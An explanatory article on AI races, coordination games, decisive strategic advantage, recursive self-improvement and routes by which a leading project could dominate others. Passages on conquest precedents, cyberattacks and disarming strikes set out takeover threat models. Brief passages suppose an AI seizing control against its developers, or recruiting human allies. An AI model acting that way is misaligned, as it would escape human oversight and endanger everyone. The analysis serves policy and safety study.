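# Global Coordination, Its Absence, and the Winner-Take-All Technology Lead

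## What are global coordination and a decisive lead, and how are they connected?

Global coordination occurs when states, or the companies and institutions within them, adjust their actions to one another's, by agreement or by mutual expectation, to reach a result that none would reach alone. Examples include arms control treaties and the common rules that let an airliner cross several countries. A technology lead is how far one actor is ahead of the next in some technology, and a decisive lead is one so large that its holder could impose its will on everyone else.

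Global coordination and a decisive lead are connected because rivals facing a powerful new technology might each prefer that all of them hold back, but each must also consider what happens to it if another gets there first. Nuclear strategists have faced this question since the 1940s, and AI has raised it again. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), RAND expects the race between the United States and China towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, to intensify amid their wider competition.

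### No authority above the great powers

Most public problems have a level of government suited to handling them. *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives the examples of local governments organising schools and national governments defending borders. No such level exists for problems that span the whole world. International law has rested on state sovereignty since the Treaty of Westphalia of 1648, so a treaty binds only the states that join it, and no majority of countries can legally compel the rest to share a burden. The economist William Nordhaus (2015) calls this the Westphalian dilemma. The nearest exception is the United Nations Security Council, whose decisions can bind member states, but each of its five permanent members can veto any decision that would bind it.

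Global coordination matters most for things whose effects cross borders. When a country burns coal, it keeps the electricity, but the warming affects everyone. If it stops, it bears the whole cost and receives only a small part of the benefit. Economists call a stable climate a global public good because everyone enjoys it whether or not they paid for it, and they call enjoying it while leaving others to pay free-riding. Nordhaus uses the failure of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, as his example of free-riding. Overfishing, epidemics and dangerous nuclear technology have the same structure.

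The problem is harsher in security, where a state that cooperates alone may lose more than money. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) observed that even states content with the status quo can fail to preserve it. No authority will enforce their promises, leaders cannot bind their successors, and a policy that would benefit everyone if all cooperated may be disastrous for a state that tries it alone. Jervis also described the security dilemma, in which many of the ways a state makes itself safer make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid Germany's coast and cut off its colonies, whatever Britain intended.

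A coordination failure is an outcome that all the actors rank below another they could have reached by acting together. Sometimes the actors do not even consider the better outcome. Jervis reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, if only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage; if only Russia did, it would gain an offensive one; and if both did, each would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. The memorandum recommended building, and did not mention the possibility that neither side would build and both would keep their money.

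Cooperation is still possible. After describing the problem, Jervis himself asked "why are we not all dead?" Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, looked for the answer in repeated dealings, where each side can respond in kind if it can tell whether the other cooperated.

### Two games

Game theory offers a simple way to describe when restraint can hold. Suppose two powers, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their work on a dangerous technology or race for it. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff.

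| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint defection. If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. So A races, B reasons the same way, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3. Joint racing is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side can gain by changing its own move alone. According to the *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Flood published the result in a RAND report two years later. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners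 to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

Suppose the technology is also dangerous to the winner, because a state that rushes may lose control of what it has built or provoke a war on the way. The payoff from racing alone then falls from 4 to 2, and the other payoffs stay the same.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

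If B races, A should still race, since 1 is better than 0. But if B restrains, A now does better to restrain as well, since 3 is better than 2. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint, and otherwise prefers to race. It has two stable outcomes, joint restraint and joint racing, and both players prefer the first. Other names for it are the assurance game and the stag hunt. The last comes from Rousseau, whose hunters can catch a stag together and eat well, unless one of them runs off after a rabbit and leaves the others with nothing. (In some versions the rabbit-chaser's meal does not depend on what the others do, while here the lone racer gets more than two racers do. The book *The Stag Hunt* counts both versions as the same game.)

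Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on what each party expects the other to do. If A believes B will restrain with probability *p*, then in the trust dilemma restraint brings A an average of 3*p*, and racing brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is therefore the better choice when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint brings 3*p* and racing brings 1 + 3*p*, so racing is better by 1 however much A trusts B. Reassurance alone does not help there, and only penalties, rewards or the prospect of future dealings can. In the trust dilemma, reassurance may be enough, which is why verification, the means by which each party checks that the others are keeping an agreement, matters so much.

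Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the second table is the right one for artificial superintelligence (ASI), by which they mean AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They take over the assumptions of those who want the United States to race: that ASI would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. A technology able to overpower a nuclear-armed state, they reply, would also be able to destroy the state that built it and lost control of it, and rivals who saw it coming would have reason to attack before it was finished. If that is correct, winning is worth much less than it looks. (The matrix printed in their paper seems to have its mixed cells the wrong way round, since as it stands restraint would pay even against a rival who races. Their text describes the game correctly.)

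The conclusion depends on leaders seeing the danger. A government that thinks the risk to itself is slight will believe it is playing the first game, and the mathematics can't show that it is wrong. More generally, the article *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate models of the conflicts people use them to explain. Two players making one choice each is a crude picture of a contest among several governments and companies over many years. The tables are still useful for showing which belief an argument for racing or restraint relies on.

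### What would make a lead decisive

People usually measure a lead by the time the next actor needs to reach the same level. The first mover is the actor that reaches a technology before its rivals. How much it gains depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first holder to others by imitation, trade, theft or independent invention. In most fields technologies do spread, and a lead brings some profit or military advantage until others catch up. People call a contest winner-take-all when they expect whoever finishes first to get all or nearly all of the value.

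The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the extreme case "decisive strategic advantage" and devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) to it. *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide by Katja Grace (2014), summarises it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A state can be much more powerful than a rival and still fall far short of this. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the political order it wanted. A state could win every battle against a weaker one and still find it too burdensome to rule.

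A holder of such an advantage might use it to form a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. Even a moral code could count, if its followers favoured one another so reliably that everyone else found it worth joining. A singleton might contain as much variety as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom thought all singletons shared the ability to solve global coordination problems.

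The opposite is a multipolar world, in which several independent powers remain and none can dictate to the rest. The world is multipolar today, and people who doubt that any lead in AI will be decisive expect it to stay that way.

Much of the case for expecting something else rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI and each improvement speeds up the next. The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by the statistician I. J. Good (1966, though usually dated to 1965). Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He was hopeful about this, and opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building the first such machine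 early.

The value of a lead depends mainly on how fast the technology is improving. With a six-month lead, the front-runner is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Bostrom's argument that a front-runner could take control draws on this effect, and it holds only if rapid improvement begins before diffusion closes the gap.

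### How leads and agreements affect each other

Fear of a rival's lead weakens restraint. Jervis thought that the security dilemma is driven most strongly by the harm a state would suffer if it held back while the other side did not, and he noted that the ultimate form of that harm is the loss of sovereignty. A rival's decisive strategic advantage would mean such a loss. The second table shows the effect by giving the power left behind −10 instead of 0 and keeping everything else the same. Joint restraint is still stable and still the best outcome for both. Racing is no more attractive than before, but restraining alone is much worse, so A now needs to be more than 11/12 (about 92 per cent) sure that B will restrain, where better than even odds were enough before.

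In the American debates about the hydrogen bomb, Jervis recounts, opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a safety margin to survive even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. The two camps could have agreed about how likely the Soviets were to build one and still have disagreed about what to do.

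Katzke and Futerman give a similar example for AI, with invented numbers. The United States puts the chance that its own superintelligence would escape control at 10 per cent. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it regards as equally bad whether China keeps control of it or not. A government that cares above all about its own survival would, from its own position, reasonably go ahead and accept a 10 per cent risk of human extinction. An agreement that cut the chance of China building a superintelligence to below 10 per cent would reverse that decision.

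This kind of fear can also bring about the outcome people fear. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI first. Based on evidence from early 2025, Mateusz found that China's leaders were mostly interested in particular applications of AI, and warned that an American crash programme could start the race it was meant to respond to.

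Some people who see the danger of a close race favor a larger lead for one side over an agreement between the rivals. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes how a neck-and-neck race would force both sides to abandon caution. He concludes that the democracies should widen their lead, since each extra month gives them more time for safety work. But a lead large enough to reassure its holder alarms everyone else. Jervis made the general point that a state which is safe because it is stronger than the others is also in a position to exploit them, so they will arm in response.

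A lead also affects coordination, because a power far enough ahead could impose limits without bargaining over them. Bostrom expected that an agency in this position could stop others from catching up, above all in the technologies its own security depended on. A power that expects to reach that position has less reason to sign an agreement today. The follower is likely to want a treaty most when the leader wants it least. If leads fade, however, the leader has a good reason to negotiate while it still has something to trade.

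Three broad outcomes are possible. The first is continued rivalry, in which several powers keep competing without binding limits, gaining and losing leads over one another. The second is dominance by one power, in which a first mover turns its lead into lasting control. The third is negotiated restraint, in which rivals agree on limits that each can check and none gains by breaking. These outcomes can overlap, because a treaty body strong enough to make every state comply would itself be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, though one the world had chosen. Bostrom thought a singleton set up in advance might share the benefits of a new technology more fairly than one that grew out of somebody's victory.

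## How could a technology lead turn into control over everyone else?

The case that a first mover could end up controlling everyone else rests on five premises:

1. One project gets ahead of all the others.
2. Its AI begins to speed up the improvement of AI.
3. The gap between the leader and its rivals then grows faster than they can close it.
4. The leader converts its more capable AI into military, cyber or political power that nobody can resist.
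5. The leader chooses to use that power.

Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give all five being true a chance of about 33 per cent. At 60 per cent each, that chance falls to about 8 per cent.

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tied the chance of a lead turning into control to the speed of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, two projects are unlikely to go through it at the same time, because rivals in past technology races were typically months or years apart. If it lasts decades, followers have time to catch up. For takeoffs of intermediate length, he thought either outcome was possible. He also described a crossover point, past which an AI system does most of the work of improving itself. Before that point, most improvements come from the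 outside world and rivals share in them, but afterwards they come mainly from the leader's own AI, and the leader can keep them to itself.

### How far ahead is far enough?

Some project is always ahead, so the first premise is easy to satisfy unless it requires a large lead. In March 2026 the lead was small. Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reported that four companies were within 25 points of one another on a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. The leaderboard uses the Elo scale from chess, on which a 25-point advantage means winning about 54 per cent of comparisons.

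The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, applied the same scale to states. An advantage of 400 points means winning about 90 per cent of the time. He claimed that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state had at least that advantage over the whole world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860, when navies had iron-hulled steamships. He then applied a forecast he had heard from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, 30 years of progress takes between about four months and three years. Kokotajlo concluded that even if progress is gradual, there is at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project will be able to take control if it wants to.

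In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses one war, the 1991 Gulf War, to argue that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technology lead was over Iraq. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the technology gap at 20 to 30 years. The coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights, none of which was exotic.

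In both arguments, if technology advances *s* times as fast as usual, a lead of *L* years is worth *s* × *L* years of ordinary progress.

| Lead | Progress 10 times faster | 50 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 months | 4 years | 8 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 25 years | 50 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 150 years | 300 years |

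A six-month lead would equal the Gulf War technology gap of 20 to 30 years only if progress ran 40 to 60 times faster than usual. Aschenbrenner imagines a century of military progress in less than a decade, which is a little over 10 times the usual speed. At exactly 10 times, a lead of two to three years would match the Gulf War gap, but a one-year lead would fall well short. He says a lead of months could be enough, but only in a rapid intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo describes a six-month lead as equal to 15 to 150 years of ordinary progress, which would require progress 30 to 300 times faster than usual. At his own figure of 10 to 100 times, a six-month lead equals 5 to 50 years.

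The speed also has to last, because two weeks at 50 times the usual rate produces only about two years' worth of progress. And it has to apply to every step from the idea to equipping soldiers, which is a much stronger assumption than fast progress in AI.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Broad measures show faster progress, but nowhere near 40 times faster. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason step by step appeared. Models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year.

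AI companies have published more direct evidence about their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures lines of code and not their value. When the company polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

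The gains are largest when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic also had Claude agents look for ways to have a weak model supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97 per cent of the performance that the strong model loses under weak supervision, while two people recovered 23 per cent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

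People are still better than AI models at deciding what to work on, though perhaps not for long. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had followed a wrong track and asked its models for a better next step. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. This is weak evidence about an ordinary working day, because the company picked moments when the person had gone wrong and another copy of Claude did the judging. Further gains are also becoming harder to measure. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) and reported that models already scored too close to the top of most of the company's autonomy tests for those tests to detect improvement.

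The parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up also limit the overall gain. If AI does 80 per cent of the work instantly and people do the other 20 per cent at their old pace, the whole job gets only five times faster. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into it, with human code review now the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. For research to go 40 to 60 times faster, the parts still done at the old pace would have to shrink to about 2 per cent of the original work.

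### When would the process sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating even with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed supply of chips. In their model this happens when

*return to research* × *research gain from better AI* × *AI gain from better algorithms* > 1.

They set the return to research at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They set the AI gain from better algorithms at 6.5, based on the past relation between computing power and scores on Epoch AI's index. The research gain from better AI must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

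They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If productivity has quadrupled since then, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point raised it by about 9 per cent, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. At 15 per cent a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high.

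So the process does not seem to sustain itself yet, but the margin is small. An average over 16 points could hide a steep recent rise. If all the gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have been worth 19 per cent. The threshold is uncertain too. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, and using that instead of threefold lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent. Two of the paper's authors, in a research note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

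Any acceleration may also be short-lived, for several reasons. New algorithms may help only in larger training runs, so progress would slow when growth in the supply of chips slows. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Some improvements have a ceiling. For example, code that already runs at half the maximum possible efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI may improve rapidly in narrow tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and much less elsewhere. A leader whose AI was far ahead only in those tasks would have less of an advantage to turn into military or political power.

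Outsiders may not be able to tell when the turning point comes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use. Each improvement leads to larger gains in later generations of AI if the number is above 1, while its effect dies away if the number is below 1. Progress can be rapid even below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anybody sees an acceleration.

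### Would the gap keep growing?

If progress accelerates, a follower can fall further behind in ability while staying the same amount of time behind. Suppose two projects follow the same curve six months apart, and each project's growth rate rises in proportion to its capability. Mathematically, such a curve becomes vertical at some date. Five years before the leader reaches that point, it is 1.1 times as capable as the follower. One month before, it is seven times as capable. No real technology follows the curve all the way, but the example shows that the leader can pull far ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that companies with small differences in skill could end up with very different capabilities.

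In Kokotajlo's model, secrecy makes the gap between the leading project and its rivals grow. Each project can use everything that anyone publishes, plus its own secret discoveries. If the world publishes 100 discoveries a year, while the leader hoards 12 and the next project hoards 10, then after five years the leader can use 560 discoveries and the follower 550. But the follower gains 110 a year, so it is only about a month behind. Hoarding gives a long lead only if the leader's secrets are a large part of all progress, or if discoveries speed up further discoveries. Kokotajlo left that feedback out of the model but expected it to make the gap grow very quickly.

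Christiano replied that hoarding a technology is expensive. A company that sells access to its technology can spend the revenue on more research and chips, so a project that sells nothing falls behind. He also expected AI and computing to take up a large share of global spending before they became powerful enough to determine who rules the world. Any project that outspent all the others would then look more like a coalition of states than a company.

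Kokotajlo answered that investors can keep an unprofitable project going for several years, and that a government could tax a booming economy to pay for a secret one. He conceded that in a very fast boom, someone who could fund the leading project one year might be too poor relative to others to fund it the next. A company could avoid part of the problem by selling access to its AI without revealing how it works, as search engines do. The two men disagreed much less about states. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up.

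Rivals can also keep a leader from pulling away by stealing its technology, copying it or sabotaging it. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that AI companies are at about level two or three on a common scale of five security levels, and only level five stops a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Such a state could steal a model's weights, the files that contain everything it has learned. Competitors can also train their own model on the answers of a better one, or sabotage the data centre where it runs. If these methods keep working, the leader might never get far enough ahead to control the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in capability would be decisive, and suggest that a leader might need to be at capability level 30 while its rivals are at level 15.

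Stealing a model is less useful if the thief can't develop it further, because the stolen copy stops improving. If progress is 50 times faster than usual, a month-old copy is about four ordinary years out of date. Aschenbrenner worries about a thief who can develop the model and might overtake the original owner by taking less care. But taking less care could also keep the thief from gaining the decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a rapid intelligence explosion makes the developer more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no human government or company holds that advantage.

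### From better AI to power over others

The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 had already deployed its better technology, with trained crews and stocks of ammunition. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition also stopped after driving Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein ruled for another 12 years.

Military forces take time to build, however good the designs are. Suppose a weapon takes two years to design and three years to test and produce. AI that makes the design work 50 times faster cuts the total from five years to just over three, so the whole process is only about 1.6 times faster. A six-month lead is then worth about ten months of ordinary progress, rather than the 25 years it would be worth if every step were 50 times faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point about robotics, which has advanced more slowly than other AI. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive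 Strategic Advantage* adds that a new weapon may need costly physical experiments, and that armed forces may have trouble integrating it with what they already use.

Aschenbrenner replies that robots would build factories that build more robots, so production would speed up as well. He also lists methods that need less production, such as hacking an enemy's forces to shut them down, or using a limited number of drones to threaten its leaders.

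Cyberattacks are probably the quickest way to turn better AI into power. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software within weeks, faster than people could fix them. A hostile actor with such a model could keep the flaws it found secret. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few cyberattacks have had a large effect, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces. That record comes mostly from human hackers, so it may be a poor guide to what AI could do. Still, temporarily shutting down a rival's systems is different from controlling the country.

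In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that a few people with modest advantages in technology, experience and cunning have conquered large parts of the world. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1510 and 1515 with at most a few thousand men at a time.

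The usual reply is that disease and local allies mostly explain the conquests. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital before the final siege, and tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities fought on the Spanish side. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, and Pizarro arrived at the end of the civil war between his sons. Disease does not explain Albuquerque's victories, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same diseases as Europeans. But he too had local help at Goa, and he seized ports and sea routes, not the large states inland.

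An AI system, or a company that had one, could recruit human allies who hoped to gain from its victory. Its rise might look like a war between human factions in which one side was getting much better advice. Many of Cortés's allies expected to keep a favoured position afterwards, and most were disappointed. These cases make it plausible that a small group could take over a divided society that does not understand the threat. They are weaker evidence about governments that have spent years discussing this danger. Conquest also took longer than the famous battles suggest, since the last Inca state held out until 1572.

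### Nuclear retaliation

None of the conquerors faced an enemy that could destroy their home cities after losing the war. A leader in AI would face that threat if it tried to control a nuclear-armed state. Pimpale breaks nuclear deterrence into three conditions. The victim's leaders must be able and willing to order retaliation, enough weapons must survive the first strike, and the retaliation must do damage the attacker cares about. An attacker could try to prevent any of these by killing the leaders, destroying the weapons, or protecting its own people with shelters and missile defences.

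Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would make this possible. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and factories could make thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. As an early sign of what defences can do, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent of 300 missiles.

Stopping 99 per cent of nuclear warheads is not enough. If each of 300 warheads has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, three will do so on average, and the chance of stopping them all is only about 5 per cent. If the attacker strikes first and destroys 95 per cent of the warheads before launch, the chance of stopping the remaining 15 rises to about 86 per cent. That still leaves a one-in-seven risk of losing at least one city, and the failures might not be independent, since a single mistake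 about where the submarines are could let many warheads through together.

The attacker would also need to know these numbers in advance, but it could never rehearse the whole operation against a real opponent. Its rival could respond to better sensors by dispersing its weapons or preparing to launch them sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that even the impression that a disarming strike was coming would push nuclear powers towards hair-trigger alert. Nuclear weapons are therefore probably the largest obstacle to domination by a state that is only modestly ahead. A lead equal to several decades of progress might overcome them, but the attempt would endanger everyone, including the leading state.

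### Would the leader use its advantage?

A power that could take control might decide not to. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while the Soviets could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, although some senior officers favoured a preventive war. Pimpale quotes President Eisenhower's objection that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". Pimpale therefore counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder would plausibly be willing to use it. For example, a disease that killed nearly everyone might be useful to a terrorist group but not to a democracy.

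Bostrom thought an AI system might be less reluctant than a human government to use a technology lead to take control. Most leaders would refuse a coin toss between ruling the world and losing their country. An AI that valued each additional resource as much as the last might accept, and it would have no rival factions or voters to persuade.

Taking control would be an easier choice if it did not require mass killing. Pimpale's definition requires only that the leader can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own. A threat would be enough if everyone believed it, but a secret weapon could not work as a threat until its owner revealed it. A leader willing to use such an advantage would also have reason to act at the first good opportunity, before rivals caught up or found a defence.

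Kokotajlo worried less about a human group taking over the world than about the leading project's AI doing so against its developers' wishes. He thought a project that kept control of its AI might use its advantage to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects rather than take over.

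## Could a lead compound into economic dominance?

A first mover might also come to dominate the others peacefully, if its economy grew until it produced nearly everything in the world. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could change the world. He does not consider whether other countries would go to war to prevent it, and his conclusions are tentative.

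If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their shares of the total never change. Economies of 60 and 40 that each grow by 3 per cent a year will still have 60 and 40 per cent of the total in a century. The result is different if an economy grows faster the bigger it gets. Suppose each grows at a rate proportional to its own output, so that the economy of 60 starts at 3 per cent a year and the economy of 40 starts at 2 per cent. An economy with starting output *Y*₀ then has, after *t* years, an output of

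*Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*),

where *k* is the constant that links growth to size, here 0.0005. Output runs to infinity when the bottom of the fraction reaches zero. For the larger economy, this happens after 1 ÷ (0.0005 × 60) years, or 33 years and four months. By then the smaller one has only tripled, from 40 to 120.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
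| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 25 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

No real economy can reach infinite output, so the argument depends on how fast growth becomes before it levels off. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for a lead to become dominance. A country with an economy 50 per cent larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 per cent. If both follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, output doubles seven times in 14 years, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

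### Would growth accelerate?

A country today can build more machines, but it can't quickly produce more workers to run them. If AI and robots could do all the work people do, a country could use its output to build more of them, and they would produce more output to build still more. Davidson expects this loop to speed up growth, though he acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

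The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) lists estimates that AI will raise output by about 1 to 45 per cent, mostly over ten years. Even 45 per cent over ten years adds less than 4 percentage points a year to growth, but output must grow by 41 per cent a year to double every two years. These estimates all assume that AI replaces only part of human labour. For an AI that could do every job, the council cites a 2001 estimate by the economist Robin Hanson of at least 45 per cent growth a year, which would be enough for Davidson's argument. The council leaves that case out of its own analysis. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will be able to do all the work or people will remain a bottleneck.

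The council's title refers to the best-known precedent, the Great Divergence. For centuries most economies grew at similarly slow rates, until the Industrial Revolution let the industrialising countries pull away from the rest. Davidson's example is Britain, whose share of world output rose from about 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. The United States now produces about a quarter of world output, or one dollar for every three produced elsewhere. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would be eight to three, and its share would be about 70 per cent.

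The precedent is weaker than it looks from this calculation. Britain's gain took four centuries, and other countries still produced 92 per cent of world output at the end of it. A country that starts at 25 per cent has to take a much larger part of the world economy to achieve the same multiple. The Great Divergence also separated a group of countries from the rest, and no single member of the group outgrew all the others. The Council of Economic Advisers itself notes that many developing countries have grown faster than the richest ones over the last 25 years.

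### Why the leader needs more than half the world economy

In the example of 60 and 40, each economy grows on its own. Countries that trade help each other grow, so Davidson treats a trading bloc as a single economy. If the United States has 25 per cent of world output and all the other countries trade with one another, those countries form the larger economy and will outgrow the United States. Only a country or bloc with more than half of world output can outgrow the rest.

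The United States and its allies may already have that much. Davidson's rounded shares for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 per cent. But a majority this thin grows slowly at first. By the formula above, a bloc that starts with 50.5 per cent still has less than 55 per cent when its output has grown tenfold, while one that starts with 60 per cent has 86 per cent.

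No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines trade ending suddenly and output falling to a third everywhere, which would leave the leader's share of world output unchanged. But the leader might lose more than others. If its output fell to a third and everyone else's fell to half, economies of 60 and 40 would both shrink to 20. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more likely, and that a country might accept a brief loss in exchange for lasting dominance.

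A bloc would also have to stay together. If 51 equal members can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25, and members who foresee this may refuse to form the bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could keep parts of the country from breaking away.

### Would the others copy the leader?

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to his argument. Copying a technology is easier than inventing it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for long periods. The leader's own companies would also help the technology spread. AI that can design and plan is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are abroad. An American company might sell a German manufacturer an AI system that shows its staff how to build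 advanced robots with their existing machines. Both companies would profit, but the robots and much of the knowledge of how to make them would be in Germany.

To prevent this, the leading country's government would have to block many sales that make the country richer. Besides having more than half of world output, the country would have to accept short-term losses and be united enough to restrain its own companies. Davidson doubts that the United States would do this to other democracies in ordinary circumstances. He thinks it more likely that an American-led bloc would try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending today's export controls on AI chips, or that a China-led bloc would do the same to the American-led one. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try, using obedient AI to enforce its orders. Davidson is unsure whether diffusion would keep an American-led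 bloc below 90 per cent of world output.

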